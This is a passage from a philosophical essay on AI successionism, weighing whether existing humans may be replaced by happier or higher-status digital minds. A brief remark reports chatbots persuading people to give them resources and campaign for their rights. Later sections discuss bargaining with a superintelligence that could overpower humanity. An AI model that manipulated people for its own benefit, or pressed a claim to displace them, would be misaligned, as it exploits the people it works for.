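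The three philosophers tentatively suggest that partiality for humanity differs from racism because only humans took part in the history through which we developed the capacities that set us apart from other animals. This may not separate species from race as sharply as they need, because nations and ethnic groups have shared histories too, and people have used these to justify favouring their own. The philosophers admit that if their idea fails, partiality for humanity may be as bad as racism.

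Even if this argument succeeds, it doesn't justify much. They change Williams's fire by putting a permanently unconscious human in one room and a friendly alien, who is a person, in another. They think we must save the alien, but may perhaps save the human if both are persons. So being human can break a tie, but being a person matters far more. To use invented numbers, if being human adds a tenth to Ana's claim, her 40 good years count as 44, still far fewer than the 80 that an alien of the same standing could lose.

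Grau would say that this misses many of the ways we value human beings as such. For example, we don't eat our dead, though they are no longer persons. But while this shows that we owe human bodies a certain respect, it doesn't settle whom we should rescue.

Savulescu also argued that species is an arbitrary category, since we would probably not be very bothered to discover that half of the people around us were made of silicon. Grau replies that the ordinary idea of a human being does not depend on chemistry or genes, and that we would still count our silicon neighbours as human. This answers Savulescu, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes that loyalty to human beings will exclude artificial successors. If silicon people who have lived among us can be human in the sense that matters, then perhaps so can a digital copy of Ana or an artificial child who grows up in a human family.

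The philosopher Shelly Kagan has argued that people can give human interests more weight without being prejudiced, and *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* defends that conclusion. If this is right, opponents of the view cannot dismiss everyone who holds it as a bigot. But the view could still be mistaken, even if people reach it honestly.

### Cohen's reason to keep what already exists

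People who don't think species matters in itself can still object to trading humanity for something better. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping existing valuable things, even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. He argues that besides valuing a thing for the amount or type of value in it, we can value it as the particular thing it is or because of its special relation to us.

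Pugh and colleagues illustrate the first kind of valuing with the Great Pyramid. If we could build a more beautiful pyramid, but only by knocking down the old one and using its site, Cohen would see a reason to leave the old one standing. For the second kind, they describe a family that keeps a worn dining table because of the conversations they have had around it. Cohen thought that both kinds apply to human beings. On his view, we have reason to preserve human beings because they are valuable creatures of a certain kind, and a further reason because they are us. He would not even want to remove all of our faults, because he thought some of them are part of what we cherish.

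This gives Ana an advantage over the new being, who does not yet exist, whether that being is a machine or another human. Cohen's reason therefore protects individuals as well as the species. But he allowed that a large enough gain can justify destroying something valuable, though we should still mourn it. If all of Bostrom's 10²³ people count towards the gain, it would seem to justify almost any loss.

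Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, raises doubts about the principle. A pleasant sensation is valuable and exists, yet we would happily exchange it for a slightly better one. We also have no reason to preserve sandcastles forever, perhaps because it is in their nature to disappear. Someone who thinks it is in the nature of human beings to grow old and die could similarly say that we have no reason to preserve Ana forever, although Ana, unlike a sandcastle, has a view about whether she should continue to exist.

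Another of Nebel's cases concerns All Souls College in Oxford, one of Cohen's favourite examples of something worth preserving. In it, the college starts hosting children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label, but we can still reverse these changes. A conservative should surely want to restore the old college, but the principle gives us a reason only to preserve the college in its present form, provided that it still has some value. Similarly, if machines had already replaced humanity and left some frozen embryos behind, the principle would give us a reason to preserve the machines' civilisation and none to bring humans back.

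Nebel discusses a different version by Scheffler, who thinks we have reason to preserve valuable things that we ourselves value. Valuing something in this sense involves being attached to it, and we cannot be attached to something that doesn't exist yet. This explains why the new being cannot compete with Ana before it is created. But if nobody else were attached to her, her protection would depend on how much she valued herself, and depressed people may not value themselves at all.

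Nebel proposes that we should be conservative about valuable things for which events can be good or bad, because we have reason to care about what is good for them. Ana qualifies, and would even if nobody loved her, but a statue does not. Humanity as a whole qualifies only if something can be good or bad for a species beyond what is good or bad for its members, which is doubtful. So Nebel's version directly protects existing persons, including digital minds once they exist, but may do little to protect the species.

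### Frick on the value of humanity

In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Frick defends almost the reverse view. He considers two reasons for preventing extinction. He rejects the first, that we should maximise the number of happy lives. He defends the second, that humanity is valuable as an end and that trying to sustain it is the appropriate response to that value. Valuing something in this way doesn't mean wanting as much of it as possible. For example, people who value the Welsh language can want it to survive without wanting everyone in the world to speak it.

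This gives Frick an answer to Glover's case, in which everyone takes a drug that makes them happy and infertile. He can say that no one has a complaint but something valuable comes to an end, without implying that couples have a reason to have as many happy children as they can.

This argument doesn't protect Ana, because humanity would survive her death. Humanity would also survive if only ten thousand people remained, so even Shiller's token population in small communities might satisfy the argument. In Frick's theory, Ana's protection comes from the separate idea that we should care about existing people for their own sake.

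It is also unclear whether artificial successors could carry on humanity's value. Frick mentions capacities such as language, rational thought, moral sensitivity and art, and conscious machines might have all of these. He could reply that a new language, however expressive, does not make up for the death of Welsh. But that reply seems to rely on Cohen's idea that we should value the particular thing and not just its valuable qualities.

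| Reason | Does it count against replacing Ana with a better-off human? | Does it count against replacing Ana with a better-off machine? | Does it count against humanity willingly dying out in favour of machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to human beings (Williams) | no | yes | yes |
| Keeping valuable things that exist (Cohen) | yes | yes | yes |
| Concern for existing things that can fare well or badly (Nebel) | yes | yes | doubtful |
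| Humanity's value as an end (Frick) | no | no | yes |

### The recent dispute about successionism

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery rejected successionism in a 2025 post, and others have since argued about it in online essays and comments. Some opponents compare a successionist to someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener and have more of whatever else visitors say they like. A visitor could reasonably refuse without being able to list everything the plastic would lack. Critics of this comparison answer that plastic is a bad replacement. They would welcome a living forest with enormous trees, plenty of animals and no ticks, and they point out that many of today's forests grew back after logging.

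The critics are probably right that some forests could be better than the ones we have. But a forest has no wish to go on existing, and replacing it is not a loss to the forest in the way that replacing Ana is a loss to her. The comparison is more useful as a warning that if we tried to list everything that makes human life good and then built successors to match, we might leave out something important and not notice until it was gone.

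Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but he is mainly interested in why it might spread whether or not it is true. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he describes the brain as a system that tries to reduce conflict among its beliefs and between those beliefs and what it observes. The tensions he mentions include the strain on people who both build AI and fear it, sadness about becoming obsolete, and the wish to be on the winning side of history. He expects people to keep recombining old ideas until they find some that relieve these tensions, such as the idea that AIs are our children.

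One reader replied that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write a similar post about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit said he had similar concerns about pessimism and agreed that several examples would have been better. His account might give someone who finds replacement suddenly comforting a reason to check the argument again, but it doesn't show whether the argument is sound.

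He does list some direct objections, and two of them are strong. He says successionists tend to defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might someday be good, and then act as if they had defended the kind we are likely to get if nobody prevents it. He also warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. Some chatbots have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for their rights, so we should be careful about trusting our judgment after a long talk with a much cleverer system.

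Another of his objections is less convincing. He says that people alive today have no right to choose extinction on behalf of all the humans who might exist later. If people who might never exist have such a claim against us, it is hard to see why conscious machines that might never exist would not.

### Testing for bias

Successionists have a psychological explanation of their own: people object to being replaced because they are attached to the way things are. People do have this kind of attachment. In a well-known experiment, the economist Jack Knetsch gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered each group a swap. About nine in ten students in each group kept what they had, though they had been given it by chance.

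Bostrom and Toby Ord propose a way to detect this bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). If people think it would be bad to increase something, such as human intelligence, we should ask whether it would be good to reduce it. If they think that would be bad too, they need to explain why the present level is best. If they can't, we have reason to suspect they prefer it only because it is the present level.

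Bostrom and Ord add a second test for people who still think the present level of human intelligence is right. In it, a chemical in the water supply is about to make everyone less intelligent, so we use gene therapy to raise our intelligence by the same amount. Years later the chemical disappears, and unless we undo the therapy, we will become more intelligent than we were at the start. Few people would want to undo it. Anyone who would keep the therapy then but refuse it now has to explain the difference.

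The first test is easy to apply to Ana. It seems bad to replace her with someone who has 80 good years ahead, or with someone who has 20. The simple explanation is that she loses her own 40 years in both cases. Hardly anyone objects to raising her own prospects from 40 good years to 80. Bostrom and Ord allow for this kind of explanation, since they accept that effects on particular people can be a good reason to resist a change. They also accept risk as a reason, and replacing humanity would be about as risky and irreversible as a decision can be.

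We learn more from the test when nobody's life is cut short. We can imagine that conscious machines have lived on Earth for thousands of years, and someone proposes that they stop making new machines so that happier humans can have the planet. If we think the machines should refuse, we are probably defending whatever valuable kind of being is already there, as Cohen would. If we would welcome the humans but object when machines replace us, we are siding with our own kind, as Williams did. A successionist will call that attitude the bias he was looking for, while Williams would call it loyalty. The test can help us see which attitude we have, but not whether we should give it up.

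Pugh and colleagues think it unclear whether Cohen's conservatism is anything more than status quo bias. One possible reply is that certain properties of a thing directly give us reason to conserve it, as *Warrants to conserve* (2021) proposes. This would answer the charge of bias, but only by giving up the idea that a thing's existence is enough reason to conserve it.

### What people say when researchers ask them

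Philosophers on every side appeal to what "we" think, and psychologists have begun to test those appeals. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) questioned 2,507 people in samples of the British public, the American public and British students. In their main design, people compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Nearly everyone can agree on how to rank these, so the researchers asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead or the one between 80 percent dead and everyone dead.

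Only about 23 percent chose the second difference, the answer we would expect from someone who cares most about all the people who could live later. The share was about 45 percent when the victims were zebras, and about 47 percent when the catastrophe made people infertile without killing anyone. It also rose when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and a clear majority chose the second difference when told that the survivors would build a far better world. Schubert and his colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering.

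The infertility version is the most relevant to a gentle replacement of humanity. When nobody dies early, more people see the end of humanity as a separate loss, which fits Frick's view better than a person-affecting one. But about half of the participants given this version still did not find extinction uniquely bad.

*Population Ethical Intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus, Mogensen and Goodwin, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Participants generally thought it good to create a new happy person and bad to create a new unhappy one. This goes against Narveson's view that making happy people is neutral, which Broome had treated as a widely shared intuition. Participants also thought a population needed more happy people than unhappy ones to be good overall, so they gave suffering more weight than happiness.

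Some of the participants' other answers are much harder to defend. They cared about average as well as total well-being, so they preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers suffered a little less than everyone else. They gave more weight to the total when encouraged to reflect. If a few minutes' thought can change people's answers, we should hesitate to treat their first answers as evidence about what is right.

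Neither study asked people to choose between humanity and artificial successors. Someone who thinks it is good to add a happy person may still be horrified at killing Ana to make room for one, and someone who thinks extinction would be terrible may not care whether human or artificial beings prevent it. The participants were mostly British and American, so people elsewhere might answer differently.

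Findings like these can refute a philosopher's claim that everyone shares an intuition, and they can show that a judgment depends on how a question is worded. They can't show that the majority is right, since most people in many societies once accepted slavery. Public opinion matters more directly to who may decide. Kulveit says that most humans want their children to inherit the future, and that replacing humans would therefore take force or trickery. A good survey could test whether most humans do want this. If he is right, a government or company that replaced humanity anyway would be overriding billions of people, even if the successors had better lives.

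## Whether more capable minds would have stronger claims than ours

In Ana's case, a good year has counted the same no matter who lives it, and she and the new being have had equal moral status. Without those assumptions, her position could be much worse. A digital mind might benefit far more than she does from the resources that keep her alive. It might also have higher moral status than she does, so that a loss to it would count for more than an equal loss to her.

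*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) uses "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency, and "super-patient" for a being with superhuman moral status. Suppose firefighters can save either Ana, who has 40 good years left, or a machine. If the machine would get 400 good years, it has a stronger claim because it has more to gain. If it would get only 40 years, each as good as one of hers, its claim could be stronger only because of its status. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks we should weight a being's interests by its status, so if the machine had three times Ana's status, its 40 years would count as much as 120 of hers.

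### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Nozick raised the first possibility as an objection to utilitarianism. He imagined "utility monsters", creatures that gain enormously more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it. Utilitarianism then seems to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza 2015) gives a milder example, a creature that gets a hundred units of pleasure from a cookie when a human gets one. Someone who wanted only to maximise pleasure would have to give it every cookie.

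Parfit found it hard to imagine a single life millions of times better than the best human one, but it is easy to imagine millions of lives. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could outnumber us and surpass us in several other ways, so the conclusion that they could have stronger claims than ours doesn't depend on any one of these advantages.

Copying is the simplest. A computer could copy an adult mind as soon as there was hardware to run it on, whereas humans need nine months to produce a baby. Digital minds could therefore outnumber us well within a human lifetime. Easy copying would also make them easy to replace. Their owners might keep deleting old versions to make room for better ones, as people do with software now. Shulman and Bostrom think a mind that could live for a very long time but faces deletion while young might have an especially strong claim to more time, so replacement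 could be a more urgent problem for digital minds than for Ana.

A digital mind with human-like abilities could probably also think thousands of times faster than we do, given enough hardware, because electronic signals travel much faster than nerve signals. If we measure its life by the time it experiences, as Shulman and Bostrom think we should, it could live a thousand years in one calendar year.

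Their suggestion about feelings is more speculative. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all chance of reproducing, but no single meal or mating brings a comparable gain. Natural selection may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Engineers could give a digital mind pleasures as intense as those pains, and could leave out the boredom that repetition brings us.

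Digital minds would probably also take fewer resources to sustain, since they need no food or housing and do not fall ill. Shulman and Bostrom suppose, for illustration, that the energy that sustains one human life for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, the energy that keeps Ana alive could run 120 digital minds for the same length of time. The table shows what 40 years of that energy could support, assuming that energy is the only resource they need, that the minds are conscious, and that running a mind faster uses proportionally more power.

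| Use of the energy | Individuals | Good years each experiences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana lives | 1 | 40 | 40 units |
| Digital minds run at ordinary speed | 120 | 40 | 4,800 units |
| One digital mind runs 120 times as fast | 1 | 4,800 | 4,800 units |
| The fast mind also enjoys each year twice as much | 1 | 4,800 | 9,600 units |

The fast mind would gain the same total as the 120 minds, but all in one life. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to confuse one mind outweighing a human with many minds doing so together. The difference matters to anyone who doubts that we should add up different individuals' claims. Each of the 120 minds would lose 40 years, just as Ana would, so someone like Taurek could still toss a coin between her and all of them. But the fast mind would lose 4,800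 years, so comparing individuals one at a time would no longer help Ana.

It is less clear that its claim would be 120 times as strong as hers. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe an 80-year-old woman with ten years left and an artificial twin with a thousand, and they say the twin's death would arguably be the greater tragedy. That seems right, but it is harder to believe that it would be a hundred times greater. McMahan's discount for weak ties to one's future self could apply here, since a being that lives for thousands of years may eventually have almost nothing in common with its earlier self. Still, the discount would have to be more than 99 percent to bring 4,800 units below Ana's 40.

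If well-being consists in getting what we want, engineers could also build minds that are very easy to please. Shulman and Bostrom's example is a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. This looks like a poor way to make a rival to Ana, because switching the mind off would not take away the one thing it wanted, since the stars would still be there.

Needing few resources to stay alive does not obviously strengthen a claim either. Some people need expensive care, and few of us think they matter less than patients whose care costs little. The doctor who treats five people instead of one does consider how much each needs, but only because there isn't enough of the drug for everyone. If the 120 minds don't exist yet, a person-affecting view gives them no claim on Ana's energy.

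Once such minds exist, simple utilitarianism implies that we should give them everything and let humanity perish, unless we are still useful to them. Shulman and Bostrom add that people who reject utilitarianism cannot entirely ignore the problem. Even if nobody violates anyone's rights, these minds could have a better claim than we do to public aid or natural resources, which might leave us with very little.

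### Whether anyone can rank above a person

A posthuman might still be our moral equal, however great its capacities. Philosophers call a being with a higher moral status than persons a "post-person", or sometimes a "supra-person". Allen Buchanan doubts that there could be one. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, explains that Buchanan treats personhood as a threshold. Once a being can reason about what to do, and it and others can hold each other accountable, Buchanan thinks that doing these things better makes no difference to its status. On this view, if someone made Ana a far better reasoner, she would be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being".

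The threshold account explains why most of us don't think murder is worse when the victim reasons much better than other people.

Agar answers with a distinction between strong and weak thresholds, which he takes from the philosopher Thomas Douglas. Beyond a strong threshold, no improvement affects moral status. Beyond a weak one, moderate improvements don't affect it, but a large enough one could. A language school might put everyone with middling Spanish in the same class, though some barely passed the beginners' course and others are nearly ready for the advanced one. Similarly, all human persons might share one moral status while much better reasoners have a higher one.

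That shows only that a higher class is possible. To show that it is likely, Agar points out that we already know of three levels: rocks, which have no moral weight; animals that can feel, which have some; and persons, who have more. He says that practical reasoning, like mathematics, has no known upper limit, so it would be surprising if there were no fourth level. He compares this to inferring that intelligent life exists elsewhere because it arose on Earth, and thinks his inference is stronger because it starts from three examples instead of one.

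However, a sheep matters more than a rock because it can feel, and its reasoning has little to do with it. Among the three examples, then, only the step from sheep to person seems to show better reasoning raising status. Even there, we might save the person first only because a person usually has more to lose than a sheep.

In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) imagines supra-persons whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. Suppose someone may kill one innocent person only if it is the only way to save about a thousand others from murder. McMahan finds it plausible that saving 900 or 950 supra-persons would also justify killing one ordinary person. It might take saving 1,100 ordinary people, or even 2,000, to justify killing one supra-person.

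But he also stipulates that supra-persons live longer and are capable of much greater well-being. Each of them would therefore lose more by dying, which might be why 900 of them seem to count for as much as a thousand of us. To test whether status alone makes the difference, we would have to imagine supra-persons who had as much good ahead of them as we do and differed from us only in how well they could think. It is much harder to see why fewer of these supra-persons should count for as much as a thousand of us.

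### What could ground a higher status

McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that merely having more of our present capacities would not raise a being's status, but he thinks an entirely new capacity might. Self-consciousness and the ability to act for reasons seem to have emerged when evolution enhanced several abilities that animals already had, so enhancing ours might produce a new capacity that we cannot easily imagine.

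One of his suggestions is a strong kind of free will, in which nothing before a choice determines what is chosen. Many people have thought that such freedom sets us above animals. If it is possible but we lack it, supra-persons might have what we wrongly believed gave us our status. His other suggestion is the ability to experience other people's mental states directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view. This might make supra-persons better moral agents than we are, because our empathy is limited.

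Both capacities could affect how we should treat a being. We might blame it more for its crimes if its choices were freer, and trust its advice more if it could feel what everyone involved was feeling. It is less clear why either capacity would make killing it worse. Kind people make better judges and friends than cruel people do, but they don't have a stronger right not to be murdered. And if philosophers proved that nobody has free will of this kind, it would be odd to conclude that Ana's life mattered less than we had thought.

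Agar thinks we should expect to be unable to describe the relevant capacity. On his view, to understand a way of reasoning properly is to be able to do it, at least haltingly, so anyone who fully understood what makes a post-person would already be one. He therefore recommends that we defer to sincere beings who think much better than we do, as a moderately talented student defers to a mathematician. (Agar himself still finds it absurd that 0.999… equals 1, but he believes it because mathematicians say so.)

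This is a reasonable policy in mathematics, where the experts have little to gain from any particular answer and can check one another's proofs. But a post-person's claim to rank above us would serve its own interests. McMahan suspects a similar bias in us, and calls the view that humans and all possible posthumans share a single top status "too congenial to be true". He is right that we should be suspicious of that view, but post-persons would have just as much reason to be suspicious of the view that they rank above us.

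*Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* argues that enhancement could lower a being's moral status rather than raise it. If moral status is an entitlement to protection, perhaps a mind with a hundred backups needs less of it than a person with none.

If supra-persons outranked us because they think so much better, it would be hard to explain why we don't outrank people with severe cognitive disabilities. McMahan notes that if we are sure we would have the same status as supra-persons despite such a large difference in capacity, that supports the equal status of disabled people, but if we think supra-persons would rank higher, that suggests status depends on capacity among humans too. He concedes that his speculations about supra-persons prove nothing.

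### Whether their rise would lower our protection

Agar thinks we should not create post-persons, even if they are possible and would always treat us exactly as we deserve, because what we deserve could change. He begins with supreme emergencies, in which many people will die unless someone sacrifices a few. His example is a nuclear reactor that will destroy a town unless some of its workers die. If post-persons existed, ordinary people would probably be the better candidates for such sacrifices, but such emergencies are rare.

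He worries more about what he calls supreme opportunities, in which a sacrifice would bring a great benefit without preventing a disaster. We do not allow doctors to kill one person in an experiment that would benefit many others, but we do allow lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. If post-persons stood above us as we stand above monkeys, they might be entitled to experiment on us, and we would make very good subjects because they descended from us.

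Whether that follows depends on why it is wrong now to kill Ana for other people's benefit. It may be wrong because she can reason about what to do, which she could still do after post-persons arrived. Agar instead thinks it is wrong because she has the highest status of anyone involved, which she would lose when post-persons arrived. His evidence is that we already let beings with higher status benefit at the expense of those with lower status, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or experiment on monkeys.

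Veterinary research suggests that he has chosen the wrong explanation. Many people think it acceptable to kill a few monkeys to find a cure for a disease that kills monkeys. No one with a higher status stands to benefit there, yet the monkeys still lack the protection that Ana has. So a being's protection does not seem to come from having the highest status among those affected, and Ana would have no reason to fear losing hers when she no longer had the highest status.

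A higher status for others could also leave most of Ana's protection intact. In McMahan's example, nobody may kill her to save a dozen supra-persons, let alone to cure their headaches. Killing her to save ordinary people would still be justified only if about a thousand lives were at stake. The only change is that saving a somewhat smaller number of supra-persons would be enough.

Buchanan doubts both that post-persons are possible and that they would harm us. Douglas (2013), in *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status*, thinks this response fails but offers a different one. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) responds to Agar, who argues that post-persons would do little to make up for what they took from us, just as we would not give an expensive new treatment to a monkey while human patients were still waiting for it. Douglas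 objects that Agar assumes post-persons would never mistreat us, whereas we often mistreat animals. The comparison can tell us what to expect from post-persons only if we ask how animals would fare if we treated them as morality requires, and in that case animals might be no worse off because we exist.

Douglas adds that even uncompensated harms could be outweighed. He imagines someone with godlike powers who can add persons to a world that contains only animals. The animals will be worse off, but many of the persons will have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas does not find it at all clear that creating them would be wrong, and he thinks the same may be true of creating post-persons. The example is persuasive partly because we are the persons in it. We would be less confident in his judgment if we considered the case from the animals' side, or if the animals understood that they had rights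 and were about to lose some of them.

If Ana herself became a post-person and remained the same individual, she would gain greater protection. Douglas counts this as another reason in favour, and it is the only one of his reasons that involves any benefit to her in return.

Persson (2013), in *Is Agar biased against ‘post-persons’?*, accepts that there could be post-persons and that creating them might be bad for us, but objects that this does not make it bad overall, because their gains might be greater than our losses. Agar (2013), in *We must not create beings with moral standing superior to our own*, replies that benefits to the enhanced cannot morally make up for victimizing the worst-off people who remain unenhanced.

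Persson's objection and Agar's argument each rely on an assumption about people who don't exist yet. Persson's objection is strongest if the good lives of possible post-persons give us a reason to create them, as the total view holds. Agar can answer that we have no obligation to create them. He compares them to very needy dependants, whose needs we can avoid by not bringing them into existence. That argument is strong before anyone creates post-persons. Once they exist, the threshold account would protect us better, because it denies that their needs would take precedence over ours.

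### Equality with machines that resemble us

Schwitzgebel and Garza defend a much less alarming idea, that some possible AIs would deserve the same moral consideration as we do. They argue that if one being deserves less consideration than another, there must be a relevant difference between them. They think there could be AIs with human-like reasoning and a human-like capacity for joy and suffering that do not differ from us in any relevant way.

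On one view, only psychological and social facts can be relevant to a being's rights. What a being is made of matters only through its effect on how the being thinks, feels and relates to others. If surgeons replaced a small part of your brain with an artificial part that did exactly the same job, you would keep all your rights. If they could repeat this until nothing natural was left, without changing your mind or your relationships, you would still have those rights. Someone could object that consciousness might fade along the way, but that would be a psychological difference, so the principle would still stand.

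Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a robot with a human-like mind that costs its maker 10 dollars a month to run. The maker decides to spend the money on a magazine subscription instead and tells the robot to be grateful for the time it has had. They compare him to parents who painlessly kill their nine-year-old because they want to buy a boat. The child would never have existed without them, but that gives them no right to end his life when it becomes inconvenient.

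By the same reasoning, if Ana depended on a machine for 10 dollars' worth of care each month, it would be wrong for the machine to let her die so that it could buy something it enjoyed more. Being made of silicon or having been designed would not make it matter more than she does. Shulman and Bostrom propose two principles under which beings that function alike and have the same conscious experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. People usually put forward such principles on behalf of machines, but the principles also rule out prejudice against humans.

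Schwitzgebel and Garza think we would owe more to AIs we had made than to human strangers, since we would be responsible for their existence and, to a large extent, for their happiness. This extra duty falls on whoever made the AI, and it doesn't give the AI a stronger claim against Ana. Parents also owe more to their children than to strangers, but they still may not take a stranger's medicine to give their child a longer life.

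The argument establishes equality only where there is no relevant difference, and some AIs might be superior in whatever we value. Schwitzgebel and Garza remark that whatever we value would have to be very unusual if no possible AI could have more of it than a human. If we value happiness, some AI could be happier, and if we value rationality, some AI could be more rational. They consider treating rationality as a threshold, as Buchanan does, so that everyone above it gets "one cookie and one vote". On this view, a superior mind would have no stronger claim than Ana.

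But a mind might be able to increase its share by dividing. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine an AI that splits into a million on 1 November. On 2 November each one collects a cookie and votes, and on 3 November they merge back into one being with a million cookies, whose candidate has received a million votes. Even if all individuals have equal claims, we still need a way to count individuals that can split and merge.

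Recent copies may not deserve full weight. If one being splits into five and somebody kills one of them ten minutes later, Schwitzgebel and Garza think this is less of a tragedy than the death of someone unique, because the others have almost all the same memories. This reasoning would weaken the claims of a million copies made yesterday, but it would weaken them much less after 20 years, when each copy would have its own friends and unfinished plans and could lose as much by dying as Ana could.

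## Whether present people and new minds must compete

Copies with friends and unfinished plans threaten Ana only if there isn't enough energy or hardware for both her and them. That may well happen on Earth. But a civilisation able to build such minds could probably also settle space, where resources are so plentiful that a tiny share might keep every living person well off.

### What a small share would buy

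Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the resources of the future. Humans could get everything, super-beneficiaries (beings far better than humans at turning resources into well-being) could get everything, or super-beneficiaries could get 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. On the total view, the split is about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think that for an ordinary human, the split may be more than 90 percent as good as humans getting everything.

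The 90 percent figure is more reasonable than it sounds, given how much energy humans would get. If people could collect 0.01 percent of the Sun's output and divide it equally, each of the 8.3 billion people now alive would have nearly a quarter of the energy that all of humanity uses today. It is hard to think what Ana would do with ten thousand times as much.

Bostrom suggests an even smaller share in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He supposes that morality might favour turning all the matter we can reach, including our bodies, into hedonium, whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. He would be inclined to keep only our own galaxy, where humans and animals could live well for billions of years, and turn the rest into hedonium.

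In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2024) cites Toby Ord's estimate that the future's resources include roughly twenty billion galaxies. Reserving one galaxy would take 0.000000005 percent of the total. If it were the size of the Milky Way, which has at least 100 billion stars, there would still be about 12 stars for each person alive. On Ord's estimate, Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01 percent comes to two million galaxies.

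Until someone settles space, people and digital minds will have to share what is on Earth, and a power shortage at Ana's hospital could still force a choice between her and a digital mind. The resources in space are a better argument against the idea that humanity as a whole has to die out. Shiller's case for letting this happen relied on resources being limited, but a single galaxy could easily support his token human population, or one a million times larger.

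### Why a maximiser would still want the rest

Someone who wants the largest possible total can answer that even a tiny share of the resources could support an enormous number of lives. By Bostrom's earlier figures, the energy of one star could run 10²⁵ digital minds, so the Milky Way's 100 billion stars could run 10³⁶. If each mind lives for a century, reserving the galaxy for us means 10³⁶ fewer digital lives every century, or more than 10²⁶ for every person now alive. On the total view, the amount lost matters rather than the percentage, so the split is still worse than giving everything to the new minds.

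One reply is that the total view might be wrong. Suppose Ben's guardian is 90 percent confident in it and gives a 10 percent chance to a view on which living people's claims come first. If she multiplies the number of lives at stake by her confidence in each view, the 10³⁶ lives outweigh living people's claims, even if she gives the total view only one chance in a thousand. If she instead divides the resources between the views in proportion to her confidence in each, living people get two billion galaxies.

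Shulman and Bostrom mention both possibilities, and find it more plausible that we should set something aside for existing humans, even if we think the new minds would probably make better use of it. A good reason to agree is that multiplying each theory's probability by the value it assigns lets any theory with large enough numbers outweigh all the others, however unlikely it is. But this won't persuade someone who has no doubts about the total view.

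That person might still accept a bargain. Suppose humans and maximisers could fight over the future, and the loser would get nothing. The split gives maximisers 99.99 percent of what they want, so they should fight only if their chance of winning is higher than that. If it gives humans 90 percent of what they want, their threshold is 90 percent. When the two sides agree about the odds, at least one must prefer the split, and both will unless the fight is extremely lopsided. If humans get only a single galaxy, as in Bostrom's example, a maximiser should settle if its risk of losing is greater than one in twenty billion.

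A fight between humanity and a superintelligence might be about that lopsided. A bargain is worth most to us while we still have something to offer, but we would need the other side to keep it long after we had nothing left to offer. Shulman and Bostrom warn elsewhere in their paper that basing what people are due on their bargaining power comes close to saying that might makes right.

### Keeping the agreement

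They think it is easier to describe a future that is good for both sides than to prevent one side from trampling the other later. That could happen without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose a government has enough energy to keep 10 billion humans alive and divides it equally among everyone who needs it. With 8.3 billion humans and 1.7 billion digital minds, each gets just what a human needs. One more mind would push each share below what a human needs to survive, but a mind that needs a hundredth as much energy would still have plenty. A million minds that doubled in number every month would reach 1.7 billion in less than a year.

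More space would only delay the shortage. If a population of 10 billion doubled every year, it would take 87 years to exceed the 10³⁶ minds that a galaxy could run. It could not spread across the galaxy in that time, because even light takes about 100,000 years to cross it. People and new minds can therefore avoid competing only if something limits how fast the new minds multiply.

Such limits on digital minds may look like discrimination, but they seem fair if we would accept them for ourselves in the same circumstances. Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. We would probably make parents show that they could support their children, or issue a fixed number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves before elections, we might make them share one vote with their duplicates.

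Someone would also have to enforce these rules against minds far more numerous and capable than we are. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the agreement and to design their successors to uphold it too. Many people would object to parents who engineered a child's wishes before birth, but Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, and that a wish to respect existing humans need not conflict with its other wishes. This is a fair defence of making minds that will not rob us, since we try to teach children the same thing, but it would be a poor one for making minds that gladly let us delete them.

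### What belongs to someone already

Carlsmith thinks we should leave others room even when we could safely take everything. He compares a total utilitarian to a machine that turns the galaxy into paperclips, because either one, given enough power, would take our bodies apart for raw material. Whether we became paperclips or hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) would make little difference to us.

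He thinks both lack what he calls niceness, which involves giving some weight to what other agents want just because they want it. If you woke up among much weaker aliens whose way of life you disliked, their wish to live would be a reason not to kill them. A nice agent also helps others when it can do so with little sacrifice, and leaving the aliens one galaxy in twenty billion must be among the smallest sacrifices possible.

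Carlsmith also describes humans who love paperclips. They are kind and obey the law, but they spend their money on paperclips and stack boxes of them in their gardens. Their neighbours may think this is a waste but have no right to seize the gardens and put them to better use. He uses the term "meddling preference" for a wish about what other people do with what is properly theirs. Anyone who ranks whole worlds by their total well-being is likely to have many such preferences, because what people do with their property can affect that total.

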